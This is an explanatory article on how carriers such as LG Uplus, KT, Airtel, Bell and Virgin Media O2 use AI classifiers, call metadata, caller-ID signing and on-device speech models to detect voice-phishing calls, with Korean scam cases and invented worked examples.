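# Real-time AI detection of scam phone calls by telecom carriers

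## Phone scams and the points in a call where they can be detected

In voice phishing, a criminal phones someone and tricks them into giving up money, passwords or control of a device. The caller usually poses as somebody with authority or a plausible reason to call, such as a prosecutor, a bank's security desk or a courier. People who complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported losing more than $2.9 billion to fake officials and fake technical support in 2025. Korean police recorded losses of 642.1 billion won (about $460 million) in the first half of that year, according to *LG Uplus*, a case study by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA.

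Mobile carriers and phone makers now use classifiers to detect scam calls. A classifier is a program that uses information about a call to score how likely it is to be a scam. If the score passes a set threshold, the system alerts the customer or stops the call. The available information changes over time. Before the phone rings, there is only a number and a history of calls. Ten minutes later there is a conversation, and an hour later there may be a withdrawal at a bank counter. Different companies hold this information.

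### A call in Jinju

On 22 May 2025, police in Jinju, South Korea, arrested a man who had come to collect a cheque for about 171 million won (roughly $124,000) from a victim in the street. According to Asia Business Daily's *Posing as Card Company and Investigative Agencies*, the gang's script began with a fake courier telling the victim that their new card had been issued. Victims who said they had never applied for a card were given a number for the card company's "emergency response team". Another gang member answered and persuaded the victim to install an app.

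The "response team" then said that someone seemed to have stolen the victim's identity. It offered to connect the call to 112, the Korean police emergency number. A fake officer said that a prosecutor in Seoul was already handling the case and transferred the call again. The fake prosecutor threatened detention and said that investigators had to verify all the money in the victim's account to close the case. The impostor told the victim to withdraw the money as a single cheque, stay away from work, and come out to hand it over when the phone rang.

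The victim did all of this except the last step. A colleague who called about the victim's absence heard the story and said it sounded like voice phishing. The victim then borrowed another person's phone to reach the real police. About nine days earlier, the same collector had taken 32 million won in cash from two people in Seoul, and nobody had interrupted their calls.

The borrowed phone matters because, once the app is on a handset, calls to the card company, the police or the prosecutors go to the gang instead. LG Uplus, one of South Korea's three mobile carriers, found the same redirection when its staff visited customers with infected phones in Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Customer Almost Transferred Money to Voice Phishing Group, Protected by LG U+* describes this variant, in which the gang has the victim install a remote-control app and uses it to plant the malicious one. The gang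 then encourages the victim to call the police, the prosecutors or the financial regulator, because it will answer whichever number the victim dials. The standard advice to hang up and call the official number therefore fails on an infected phone.

Gangs can easily find people to call. In 2022, sellers on the messaging service Telegram openly advertised databases of names, mobile numbers and birth dates for tens to thousands of won per record, according to Asia Business Daily's *Only the Latest DBs Are Sold*. Large leaks add to the supply. One at the online retailer Coupang exposed the details of 33.7 million customers. The Korea Times' *Police warn of phishing surge after Coupang data leak, citing new tactics* (2025) reports a police warning that scammers were already citing the leak to explain an unrequested card, though police had not yet confirmed any losses from it. Accurate personal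 data makes a scammer's story more believable. In Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, an IT professional in California describes a call that appeared to come from his bank. The number looked correct, and the caller knew his name and address.

Other gangs have used the same card story. Police in Gangwon province linked one ring in China to 118 victims and about 10 billion won between January 2025 and March 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Police bust China-based phishing ring with local police* (2026), its members played card couriers, card-company security staff, police officers, regulators and prosecutors.

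Scammers can go much further than threatening detention. A gang in Bangkok that took about 6.7 billion won from 68 people made victims stay alone in a motel and showed them fake detention warrants (서울신문, *모텔 가두고 "신체검사"라며 나체사진 요구…67억 뜯은 보이스피싱 조직*, 2026). In another case, a fake prosecutor ordered a victim in their thirties to write a letter of remorse to family and friends, and the victim then sent 97 million won in three transfers within eight minutes (전, *8분 만에 9700만원 송금"…'반성문' 가스라이팅에 무너진 2030*, 2026).

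### Before the phone rings

Before the customer picks up, the evidence is call metadata held by the carrier, which is everything the network records about a call except what is said: numbers, times, durations, routes and calling patterns. Judging a call from its metadata at this stage is called pre-answer scoring. Its strength is that the carrier can see how many other people a number has called that day and how quickly they hung up, while the customer sees only an unfamiliar number.

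Detection based on the caller's number is limited because the number can be faked. Caller ID spoofing, which makes a false number appear on the recipient's screen, is possible because the calling side supplies the number when it sets up the call. Many internet-telephony providers let customers enter any number they like. A company may legitimately use this to show its main switchboard number on every outgoing call, but a criminal can use it to show a bank's real number. If that number is in the recipient's address book, some phones will display the saved name beside it. Carriers in the United States and Canada now attach a digital signature to calls on the internet-based parts of their networks, with which the originating carrier vouches for the number. Gangs can get around this check with relay devices, which hold many SIM cards and make overseas calls appear to come from ordinary domestic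 numbers. *해외 보이스피싱 번호가 '010' 둔갑… 불법 중계기 운영한 일당 덜미* (서울신문, 2026) describes such devices, which Daegu police found in 13 flats and guesthouses.

### While it rings

At this point the handset can also use the customer's contact list, which the carrier lacks. Samsung's phone app, for example, looks up numbers the customer has not saved and flags suspected spam or phishing on the incoming-call screen. The customer has a few seconds to read the warning and decide whether to answer.

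Such labels depend on the list of numbers behind them. In *I know my data doesn't leave my phone* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), one participant had installed a Korean app that checked callers against a blacklist. The app did not recognise a scammer's number, and the participant spent a long time talking to the scammer, who knew personal details down to a friend's circumstances. In the Jinju script, the victim placed the call on which the decisive conversation took place, so a label on incoming calls could have helped only with the courier's call.

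### During the conversation

Once someone answers, a scam can be detected from speech during the conversation, which is called in-call detection. Park and colleagues, citing Korea's internet security agency, put the average Korean voice-phishing call at ten minutes. That gives a classifier some time to detect the scam, but the eight-minute transfers show that little time may remain once the victim is convinced.

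LG Uplus's call app, ixi-O, follows the usual steps. One model finds the speech in the audio, another transcribes it, and a small language model checks whether the text so far is likely to be voice phishing. A separate model checks whether software generated or altered the voice (synthetic-voice detection). GSMA's *Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025) describes all of these models as running on the phone, with alerts by sound and pop-up. LG Uplus and its rival KT also offer voiceprint matching, which compares the caller's voice with features extracted from recordings of known criminals.

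Carriers can also detect signs of a scam without the call's audio. LG Uplus tracks the servers that gangs use to distribute and control their malicious apps. When a subscriber's phone contacts one, the carrier can block the connection and share the data with police. In a case like Jinju, that contact might be the clearest sign of a scam that anyone outside the conversation could detect.

### When the bank sees the payment

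The bank knows the amount, the destination account and the customer's past habits, but it normally knows nothing about the phone call. Its fraud detection system compares the transaction with those habits. Gangs have adapted by moving money through the accounts of ordinary people with no criminal history, whose transfers look normal. In Jinju, the customer asked for their own money as a cheque, so there was no transfer to inspect.

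Bank staff sometimes detect the scam. In October 2026, a bank employee in the port city of Mokpo reported an elderly customer who was trying to withdraw a large sum in cash. An officer then left a bag containing a loudspeaker at the drop-off point and arrested the collector (김, 2026, *돈 챙기러 간 보이스피싱범, 오히려 속았다…경찰의 '깜짝 기지'*). The customer had left their mobile phone at home, so they could not have seen a warning on its screen while at the bank.

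In the UK, the carriers EE, Vodafone and Virgin Media O2 supply banks with real-time network data while a payment is in progress, through a service named Scam Signal. The bank weighs this data alongside its own customer and payment records. The service targets authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer personally. This type of fraud cost £450.7 million in the UK in 2024. According to GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025), fraud that begins over telecom networks makes up 16% of these cases and 36% of the losses, compared with 70% and 29% for fraud that begins online. By these figures, the average loss in a telecom case is more than five times that in an online case.

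### On the phone or in the network

Analysis can run on the customer's phone (on-device), so the audio need not leave it, or on the carrier's equipment (in-network). For metadata, in-network analysis makes most sense, because the carrier already has the records and nobody else can compare a caller's behaviour across millions of customers.

Because a carrier transports the audio of a call, it could in principle analyse the speech centrally. This would cover every customer, including those with old or cheap handsets, and require no installation, but it would also put everybody's private conversations through a company's computers. According to a February 2026 announcement by South Korea's science ministry, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*, Samsung and the carriers SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus all analyse call content on the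 device. Google does the same with Scam Detection on its Pixel phones and, in the United States, on Samsung's Galaxy S26.

Running scam detection on the phone itself can strain an older handset. When Park and colleagues ran a speech recogniser and a scam classifier on a 2017 Samsung phone, the two programs used about 41% of the processor's capacity and warmed the phone by nearly 16°C. Newer phones handle the load better, so coverage depends on which phone a customer owns. According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, the feature works only on the Pixel 6 and later in the United States and on the Pixel 9 and later in the other countries where it operates. The customer also has to switch it on. An on-device detector may have to run alongside malware that scammers have installed. LG Uplus sends its warnings about malicious apps through the messenger KakaoTalk because criminals can intercept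 and delete text messages on an infected phone.

Android restricts call recording by outside apps, which partly explains why most of these services come from a phone maker or a carrier with its own calling app. Specialist suppliers sell mostly to those companies and to banks. One supplier, AB Handshake, launched an in-network service with Vodafone's procurement arm in July 2026. GSMA's *AB Handshake and Vodafone Launch Voice Protect* (2026) describes it as a platform that other mobile operators can buy to detect and prevent spam, scam and spoofed calls. In Britain, the network company JT and the software firm FICO link the carriers to the banks that use Scam Signal.

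### Labels, warnings, blocks and mistakes

A detection system can respond to a suspected scam call in one of three ways. It can label the call on the incoming screen and let the customer decide whether to answer. It can warn the customer during the conversation. SK Telecom and Samsung both use two levels of alert, and Google's phones play a sound, vibrate and show two buttons, one to end the call and one marked "Not a scam". The third option is to block the call before it connects. Errors do more harm as the response gets stronger. A customer can dismiss a mistaken warning with a tap, but a hospital whose call the network has blocked may never learn why nobody answered.

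How often such errors happen takes four numbers to describe. Suppose a system analyses 100 calls, of which 10 are scams, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam calls | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest calls | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All calls | 17 | 83 | 100 |

In an example of 100 analysed calls, 10 are scams, and the system flags 8 of those and 9 of the 90 honest calls. The base rate, the share of all analysed calls that are scams, is 10%. Recall, the share of scam calls flagged, is 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of honest calls flagged, is 10%. Precision, the share of flagged calls that are scams, is 8 in 17, or about 47%.

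Companies do not always use these terms this way. A FICO consultant credits Scam Signal with "a false positive rate of 3:1", which in banking usually means three false alarms for each real fraud. That would be a precision of 25%, but the ratio does not show what share of legitimate payments the system flags.

Figures from Korean banks show how low precision can fall in practice. In 2025, the fraud detection systems of the five largest banks flagged 1.11 million transactions as suspected voice phishing. The banks took temporary measures against 157,000 of them and confirmed 8,760 as fraud, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). That is about 5.6% of the transactions the banks acted on and 0.8% of those flagged. The second figure may be too low because the banks counted only frauds they confirmed after stepping in, which leaves out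 any among the roughly 950,000 flagged transactions they let through.

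## Classifiers that judge a call before it is answered

Pre-answer scoring is similar to the checks that banks run on payments. The carrier compares a number's calling behaviour with that of ordinary numbers and gives it a higher score the more it differs.

### What the call records show

In September 2024, the Indian operator Bharti Airtel began scoring calls to its customers before they are answered. It has described its inputs in more detail than the other carriers discussed below have. According to GSMA's *Airtel use case* (2025), the inputs include the rate of calls, the ratio of incoming to outgoing calls, how often the SIM or handset changes, unusual geographic spread and signs of automated dialling. Firstpost's *Airtel plans on curbing scam calls using AI* (2024) adds unanswered calls and complaints, and gives a total of 250 parameters.

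Most of these inputs are useful because a scam call centre has to ring many strangers to find one who believes the story. Friends and colleagues call an ordinary person back, but a number that dials strangers all day receives almost no calls. Many of its own calls are short or unanswered because people hang up or ignore the phone. Geographic spread distinguishes a caller who dials every region in an afternoon from a plumber whose customers live nearby.

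The network reads each phone's serial number, the IMEI, when the phone connects, so a carrier can detect when a SIM moves to a different handset. Most people keep one SIM in one phone for years, and Bharti Airtel's *Airtel cracks down on SPAM* (2024) describes frequent IMEI changes as a typical indicator of fraud.

The calling pattern also depends on the type of fraud. In a Wangiri scam, the caller hangs up after one ring and hopes the victim will call back an expensive international number, so the call record contains a burst of one-ring calls. A voice-phishing gang's record may contain hundreds of very short calls and a few that last ten minutes or more.

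The caller's own carrier has the most information, because it knows the SIM's age and which handsets have used it. When a call comes from another network, the recipient's carrier knows little beyond the number, the route and the number's past calls to its own customers. Rules that India's telecom regulator, TRAI, amended in September 2026 require operators to share numbers that are probably being used to send spam, according to Deccan Chronicle's *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Rules, Brings AI-based Detection, Automated Calls Under Framework* (2026).

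### One number's record, scored

Suppose a carrier has the following record for one number. All the figures are invented, including the points, which stand for the weights a real classifier would learn from past cases.

| Record | Suspicious number | Typical private customer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made today | 412 | 6 | +3.0 |
| Calls received today | 2 | 5 | +1.5 |
| Median length of answered calls | 11 seconds | 95 seconds | +1.5 |
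| Regions called today | 19 | 2 | +1.0 |
| Age of the SIM | 3 days | 4 years | +1.0 |
| Handsets that held the SIM this week | 3 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Reports from recipients | 6 | 0 | +2.5 |

The classifier starts every phone number at a score of −8 and adds points for each suspicious entry. It then turns the total, *s*, into a probability with the logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The typical customer gets no points and stays at −8, a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The suspicious number gets 12 points and reaches +4, a probability of about 98%.

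A carrier that labels calls above 80% and blocks them above 99% would label this number. If more complaints raise the points for reports from 2.5 to 3.5, the total becomes +5, the probability passes 99%, and the carrier blocks the number.

A bank's call centre that rings customers about expiring cards has a calling pattern similar to a scam gang's. It makes hundreds of short calls to many regions and receives few, which gives it 7 points and a 27% probability of being a scam caller. If six irritated customers report it, the probability rises to 82% and the bank's calls carry a warning.

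Real models have many more inputs and may combine them in more complex ways than a simple sum. Carriers keep the details secret. Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, let Bell Canada withhold much of its method because criminals could use those details to evade the system (CRTC, 2020).

### Reports, blocklists and reputation databases

To set such weights, a carrier needs examples of numbers it already knows are bad. Airtel analysed call patterns on its network for six months before the launch, according to its chief executive's letter to customers, as summarised in TelecomTalk's *Bharti Airtel’s CEO Explains How they are Fighting Spam and Fraud*. In Britain, customers can report suspicious calls and texts to 7726 for free. Virgin Media O2 (2026) uses those reports to investigate and block fraudsters' mobile numbers and to refine its blocking.

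Reports are an imperfect measure of fraud. People report calls that annoy them, but victims who still believe the caller don't report the call. A classifier trained on complaints will therefore be better at finding nuisance callers than skilled criminals. The labels shown on phones often reflect this. Airtel's "Suspected SPAM" covers both persistent insurance salesmen and scammers posing as prosecutors. Bell's *Suspicious call detection* describes two labels, "Likely Fraud" and "Possible Spam".

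Some carriers buy this judgement from a specialist that keeps a reputation database, which records what is known about each number's past behaviour. According to Hiya, an American company, it supplies O2's Call Defence and, since April 2026, the equivalent feature at Vodafone UK. GSMA's *Virgin Media O2 partners with Hiya* reports that Hiya's software decides whether to flag a call as suspected spam or block it as fraud, and that carriers can add detection models built on their own data. Because both networks use Hiya, a mistake about an honest number could affect calls on both.

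A wrong label may also reinforce itself. Virgin Media O2 reports that customers answer calls labelled "suspected scam" 42% less often than unflagged calls, and that those calls are 89% shorter. Part of the difference must come from the calls themselves, since people hang up on scammers anyway. If the label also causes some of it, more of a mislabelled business's calls will go unanswered or end quickly, which will lower its score further.

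Carriers have responded by giving honest firms a way to identify themselves. In May 2025, Airtel launched a service that shows recipients a caller's verified company name, after recognising that its filter could flag legitimate businesses, according to the company's account in GSMA's *Bharti Airtel*. More than 200 firms had signed up to a similar O2 service, Brand ID, when O2 launched Call Defence in November 2024. Bell advises customers to save important numbers, such as a doctor's or hospital's, in their contacts. This guards against a wrong label, but it also helps a scammer who spoofs the hospital's number.

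### Milliseconds to decide

The carrier has to finish scoring a call while setting it up, or the warning will arrive after the customer has picked up. In Airtel's launch release, managing director Gopal Vittal says the system processes 1.5 billion messages and 2.5 billion calls every day "in 2 milliseconds", which cannot be literally true. Firstpost more plausibly reports that the algorithm takes 2 milliseconds to analyse a call's 250 parameters. Airtel's figure of a trillion records a day fits this reading, because 250 parameters for each of 4 billion calls and messages is exactly one trillion.

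2.5 billion calls a day is an average of about 29,000 every second. Some of the work can be done in advance. Vittal's letter describes a growing list of spam numbers. Once a number is on the list, every later call from it automatically triggers the alert, so the network only needs to look the number up.

Whether the label then appears on the screen depends on the handset. Airtel's alert requires a smartphone that supports VoLTE, the technology for carrying calls over a 4G data network. On iPhones, O2's alert requires iOS 18 or later. Android phones often have their own spam protection, which Bell warns may override the carrier's label.

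Blocking a call requires more certainty than labelling it. Between May 2025 and June 2026, Bell's detection feature labelled 426 million calls and blocked 113 million, according to iPhone in Canada's *The Bell Network Can Now Detect Spoofed Calls Before They Reach You* (2026), an article that Bell paid for.

### What a signed number proves

A number's reputation is worth little if the caller has spoofed the number. The signatures that American and Canadian carriers attach to calls come from a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which works in three steps:

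1. When a customer places a call, the originating carrier creates a small data record containing the calling number, the number dialled and a grade. Grade A means that the carrier knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. Grade B means that it knows the customer but cannot confirm the number. Grade C means that it knows only the gateway through which the call entered its network, as often happens with calls from abroad.
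2. The carrier signs the record with a secret key and sends it along with the message that sets up the call.
3. The recipient's carrier checks the signature against a public certificate. If the record is intact, the phone may show a sign such as a green check mark next to the number.

The check mark verifies only the number, not the caller's intentions. A criminal who takes out an ordinary phone contract and calls from that number qualifies for a grade A, and a relay device full of genuine SIM cards can get one too. The system also depends on the originating carrier being honest and careful. In August 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission settled a case over AI-generated robocalls that had valid signatures even though their caller ID was spoofed.

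A missing or low grade proves just as little. Older parts of the telephone network cannot carry the signature, so calls that pass through them lose it. An honest company may get a B because the carrier has not registered the extensions on its internal exchange. The standard lets carriers decide what to do with a call that fails the check, and a carrier that blocked every such call would cut off many honest callers.

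The signature is more useful as an input to a score. If a careful carrier grades a call A, the number's history probably belongs to whoever is calling now. If the grade is C, the history may belong to an innocent person whose number the caller has spoofed. British carriers lack this input for domestic calls because the regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to introduce call signing.

### Metadata alone, or speech as well?

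Press accounts often blur the distinction between what a system can analyse before a call is answered and what it can analyse only afterwards. *Can AI help stop “Wangiri” and voice spoofing?*, de Looper's article for RCR Wireless, describes carriers using audio fingerprinting to stop synthetic voices "before the phone rings". But the caller's voice reaches the line only once somebody answers. A system could analyse it earlier only by answering the call itself and getting the caller to speak, and none of the four carriers here describes doing so.

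Airtel lists only signals that a network can measure without listening to calls, such as call frequency, duration, usage patterns and IMEI changes. The Fraud Alert it added in 2026 works during a call, but it also relies on timing rather than speech. Banks text customers a one-time password to approve a payment, and scammers try to talk them into reading it out. When a password is due to arrive during a suspicious incoming call, Airtel warns the customer about agreeing to its delivery while still on the line, according to Eastern Mirror's *Airtel launches real time OTP fraud protection*. TelecomTalk's *Bharti Airtel introduces AI alert to curb OTP-led banking fraud during calls* confirms that the network matches passwords to calls and that customers need no app.

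**Vodafone UK** launched Scam Call Protection on 15 April 2026. Vodafone (2026) says it flags known scam numbers and "unusual activity" with an on-screen alert before the customer answers. This suggests it uses only metadata, though Vodafone does not list the features the system uses. The service is part of a security package that costs £2 a month after three free months, so many Vodafone customers will not have it.

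**Virgin Media O2** is more explicit, saying in its launch announcement for Call Defence that the AI analyses "call number behaviour" in real time. In its March 2026 update, the company calls this "phone number behaviour" and adds that the analysis applies to calls from unknown numbers. Call Defence labels suspicious calls and blocks known fraudulent ones. Unlike Vodafone, Virgin Media O2 includes the service at no extra cost.

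**Bell** describes several systems on a page for business customers, though press reports tend to merge them. A fixed rule blocks impossible numbers, such as 000-000-0000 or anything longer than 15 digits. Since 2020, a separate AI system has looked for anomalies in all voice traffic that starts on, ends on or passes through Bell's network. Bell reviews each anomaly and, if it confirms fraud, blocks later related calls.

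The regulator's files on this older system give the clearest evidence that it does not listen to calls. Bell built it on tools at the gateways of its signalling network, which carries the messages that set up calls, not the conversations. CRTC (2021) notes that every carrier collects the same data in the normal course of providing its service. Bell told the regulator that it analyses only aggregate data that do not identify individuals.

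When Bell blocks a call, it tells neither the caller nor the recipient, and the caller hears a busy tone. At the time of the 2021 decision, 38% of the blocked calls were passing through Bell's network to other carriers' customers. Bell reported no confirmed false positives among the 1.1 billion calls it blocked between July 2020 and October 2021. Two academics who intervened in the case, Fenwick McKelvey and Reza Rajabiun, argued that this was probably because the complaints process was cumbersome. The CRTC accepted that the lack of confirmed errors did not prove there were none, but after reviewing Bell's checks itself, it concluded that the risk was extremely low.

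Suspicious Call Detection, the labelling feature, followed in May 2025. Bell's customers cannot turn it off. In July 2026, Bell added a model for spoofed calls, which account for roughly 40% of the complaints about unwanted calls that the CRTC receives. Bell (2026) says the model identifies "suspicious spoofing activity in real time" but does not name its inputs. The label appears while the phone is ringing, so the model cannot be using the conversation. A carrier could, for example, detect spoofing when the displayed number belongs to one of its own customers whose phone is not making a call. At launch, Bell expected the model to intercept 60% to 70% more suspicious calls.

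### Numbers without a history

These systems all score a number on its past activity, so they have no history to use when a number is new. On its first call, the hypothetical SIM in the table gets one point for being new, and its probability of fraud is about 1 in 1,100. If the points for call rate apply only above 100 calls a day, the first 100 people it calls will see no warning, even if every other sign except complaints is present. The 101st call raises the probability from 18% to 82%. A real system can use shorter time windows to react to a sudden burst, but a gang can also divide the same 412 calls among ten SIMs so that each makes about 41.

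Human review adds delay, and calls go through in the meantime. The CRTC requires Bell to report the average time between detecting an anomaly and blocking a call. A number's bad reputation can also take too long to remove. Rogers, a rival carrier, warned the regulator that Bell might block an unassigned number and that the block could then affect an honest customer who later received it.

Some scams show none of the statistical signs of a mass campaign. De Looper gives the example of a single call from a plausible number, in which the caller uses a cloned voice to impersonate the victim's boss or relative. A criminal who makes that call from a four-year-old SIM scores −8 in the invented model, the same as the victim's real relatives.

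## Classifiers that listen to the conversation

A scammer with an old SIM and a single target may leave nothing unusual in the call records, but they still have to persuade the victim to hand over money. In-call detection analyses the conversation as it happens.

### From sound to text

During a call, a phone handles two streams of sound, the customer's voice from the microphone and the caller's voice from the network. A detector benefits from having both and keeping them apart. A courier reading out a code is probably harmless, but when a customer reads one out to a stranger, the theft may be happening.

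A phone maker can give its own calling app access to both streams, but Android's limits on call recording make this harder for outside developers. KT offers its WhoWho service to Android users on any carrier, but they have to install a separate call recorder as well as the WhoWho app, according to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year*. On Pixel phones, Google plays a beep at the start of a monitored call and every few minutes afterwards to let everyone on the call, including any scammer, know that detection is on.

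LG Uplus's ixi-O first picks out the stretches of audio that contain speech, so its larger models do not have to process silence. The speech recogniser then transcribes the speech a few seconds at a time. Shorter pieces produce text sooner but give the recogniser less context for telling similar words apart.

Speech recognition errors may not reduce accuracy much. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) compared several large language models on 100 Turkish calls. The models did almost as well with raw transcripts as with transcripts that a person had corrected. They did worse with the audio itself, mainly because their content filters blocked calls with swearing, threats or police impersonation. A carrier that adapted a general-purpose model would have to make sure that the model's filters did not block the scam calls it was meant to detect.

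### Scoring an unfinished conversation

The text goes to a small language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot but with far fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model only has to estimate how likely the conversation is to be a scam. A list of forbidden words would work poorly, because real banks also talk about accounts, transfers and fraud.

LG Uplus trained its model on records of real voice-phishing crimes from the police and South Korea's National Forensic Service, after software had removed personal details, according to GSMA. The first version of KT's detector looked for statements related to financial fraud in the live transcript, and KT tuned it with anonymised scripts from the forensic service, according to Mobile World Live.

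Suppose a phone shows "suspicious" above a score of 0.70 and "dangerous" above 0.95. With invented scores, a call like the one in Jinju might go as follows:

| Time | Latest part of the conversation | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | A courier has a new credit card to deliver | 0.08 | None |
| 2:00 | Somebody may have stolen the customer's identity | 0.41 | None |
| 4:30 | A prosecutor is investigating and the customer must tell nobody | 0.83 | "Suspicious" |
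| 7:00 | The customer must withdraw all their money as one cheque | 0.98 | "Dangerous" |

Lowering the first threshold to 0.40 would bring the warning forward by two and a half minutes, but the phone would also warn customers whose real bank was calling about a stolen card. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) describes this trade-off between accuracy and timeliness as a key lesson from an earlier system that used live transcripts to warn users. Two alert levels reduce the problem, because the phone can give a mild warning early and keep the loud one for stronger evidence.

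The phone also needs a rule for updating the score. It can run the whole transcript through the model again each time, which takes longer as the call goes on, or it can score short pieces separately and combine the results. StreamFraudNet, the system Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026) built in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, takes the second approach and works directly on the sound instead of a transcript.

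StreamFraudNet cuts the call into two-second pieces and scores five consecutive pieces at a time. The first score therefore arrives after ten seconds, and a new one follows every two seconds. The system then takes a weighted average of all the window scores so far. If window *i* has the score *sᵢ*, its weight is

*wᵢ* = e^(*q·sᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(*q·sⱼ*)

where the model learns the number *q* in training. A positive *q* gives high-scoring windows more weight. Take *q* = 5 and suppose that the first three windows score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The plain average is 0.37, but the third window receives 96% of the weight and the combined score is 0.87. One alarming passage can therefore trigger a warning even if the rest of the call sounds harmless.

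The effect fades in a long call. Suppose the alarming passage affects five overlapping windows and every other window in a ten-minute call scores 0.1. The combined score at the end is then 0.49, although the caller has retracted nothing. A commercial system would need some way to retain the peak, such as keeping the warning on the screen once it appears.

Vo and colleagues measured how early the score becomes useful by calculating its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scam call scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The ROC-AUC was 0.953 after 10 seconds, 0.984 after 20 and 0.996 after 60. But the calls were scripted dialogues read aloud by software, and the researchers cut each one off at 94 seconds. A real gang can spend longer than that on the courier story before mentioning money.

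### Fitting the models onto a phone

Calling StreamFraudNet "small" can also be misleading. The part that Vo and colleagues trained has about 0.95 million parameters, but it depends on a ready-made speech encoder, a model that converts sound into numbers, and the encoder brings the total to 95.3 million.

The usual way to shrink a model is quantisation, storing each parameter with less precision. At 32 bits each, 95.3 million parameters take up about 381 megabytes. At 8 bits they take up 95 megabytes and at 4 bits 48, but 4 bits can represent only 16 values. If the nearest available values are 0.2 and 0.3, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The rounding errors are tiny, but together they can change the score of a borderline call. LG Uplus uses a quantised model in ixi-O.

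A developer can also start with a model that has fewer parameters. Google tried this in its American beta test, running Gemini Nano on the Pixel 9 and smaller models on the Pixel 6 and later phones. Google reports in *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* that Gemini Nano outperformed the smaller models, so the company expanded the beta to Pixel 9 owners first. American owners of older Pixels now have the feature too, but their phones still use other models.

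Academic results also suggest that larger models are more accurate. On 7,021 Mandarin calls, StreamFraudNet classified 71% correctly, while a much larger audio model that reasons before it answers reached 84% in an earlier study. The two systems were trained differently, so size may not explain the whole gap.

Speed also matters, because a detector that falls behind the conversation will warn too late. On four threads of a server processor, StreamFraudNet took about 5 seconds per call, or 4.4% of the average call length of 110 seconds. On a phone ten times slower, it would occupy the processor for 44% of the call, close to the load that Park and colleagues measured on their 2017 Samsung.

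The easiest way to save power is to analyse only some calls. Samsung's detector analyses only calls from unknown numbers. SK Telecom skips saved contacts and the official business numbers in its own directory. Google's Scam Detection runs only on calls that the phone has already identified as potential scams, and never on calls with contacts. These exclusions also protect private conversations and prevent many false alarms, but a scammer can avoid analysis by spoofing a number in the customer's address book.

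Google has a separate feature for that case, which checks the caller's phone instead of the voice. When a contact calls and both people use Google's phone app, the caller's phone sends a silent signal to the other phone. If the signal is missing, the app can warn that the call may be fake. This protects only customers whose contacts use the same app.

### Matching a voice against known criminals

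Voiceprint matching uses the sound of the caller's voice rather than the words in a transcript. A speech model turns a few seconds of speech into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. The phone compares the caller's list with stored lists from known criminals and shows a warning if one is close enough.

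KT added speaker recognition to its service on 30 July 2025 in version 2.0. Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition* reports that the National Forensic Service spent about ten months preparing recordings from reported scam calls. LG Uplus followed with ixi-O, SK Telecom announced in February 2026 that it planned to add voiceprint matching, and in July Samsung and the forensic service applied for the legal exemption they need to offer it, according to 이데일리's *범인 동의 없어도 성문 분석"…AI 보이스피싱 방지 앱 나온다* (2026).

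Matching a caller against a collection of criminals' voices is harder than a bank's voice check, which compares a customer with one stored voiceprint. Suppose the chance of a false match with any one criminal is 1 in 1,000 and the collection holds 1,000 voices. If the comparisons were independent, an honest caller would have a 63% chance of matching at least one of them. Lowering this to 1% would require a false-match rate of about 1 in 100,000 per voice, and a threshold that strict would also miss more criminals. A gang can also avoid the check by hiring someone whose voice isn't in the collection.

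Telephone compression removes some of the detail in a voice, but there is only limited evidence that this harms voiceprints. *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports average results for 12 voice encoders on English recordings before and after compression with common telephone codecs, the methods networks use to compress speech and rebuild it at the other end. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers at the same rate, was 10.9% on clean recordings and between 10.5% and 11.5% after compression. The encoders differed from one another by much more. In one collection of speakers with foreign accents, the error rate was 17.9% even without compression, so who is speaking may matter more than the codec.

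Extreme compression makes speaker verification less accurate. In *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (2025), one encoder's error rate rose from 0.86% to 10.29% when an AI-based codec compressed speech to 1.5 kilobits per second. The older GSM mobile codec uses 13 kilobits per second.

### Detecting a synthetic voice

Synthetic-voice detection compares the caller's speech with general characteristics of human and machine-made speech, so it needs no earlier recording of the speaker. LG Uplus added it to ixi-O in June 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*, the feature looks for unnatural pronunciation and abnormal frequency patterns, and needs about five seconds of audio. The company trained it on 3,000 hours of data, which it counts as about 2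 million calls. That averages 5.4 seconds per call, so these are probably short clips, not whole conversations.

Telephone compression is a more serious problem here. Older telephone codecs sample the sound 8,000 times a second, which removes every frequency above 4,000 Hz. They then simplify what remains in ways listeners hardly notice. The traces that speech software leaves are often just as hard to hear, so the codec can remove them too.

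Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained a simple detector on 36 measurements of clean speech. Its equal error rate was 9.5% on clean speech and 23.5% on a second set of recordings, most of which had passed through telephone or internet codecs. Compression was only part of the cause, because the second set also came from speech generators that were not in the training data. But the error rate varied by 13 percentage points with the transmission method, and it was least stable on narrow telephone bands.

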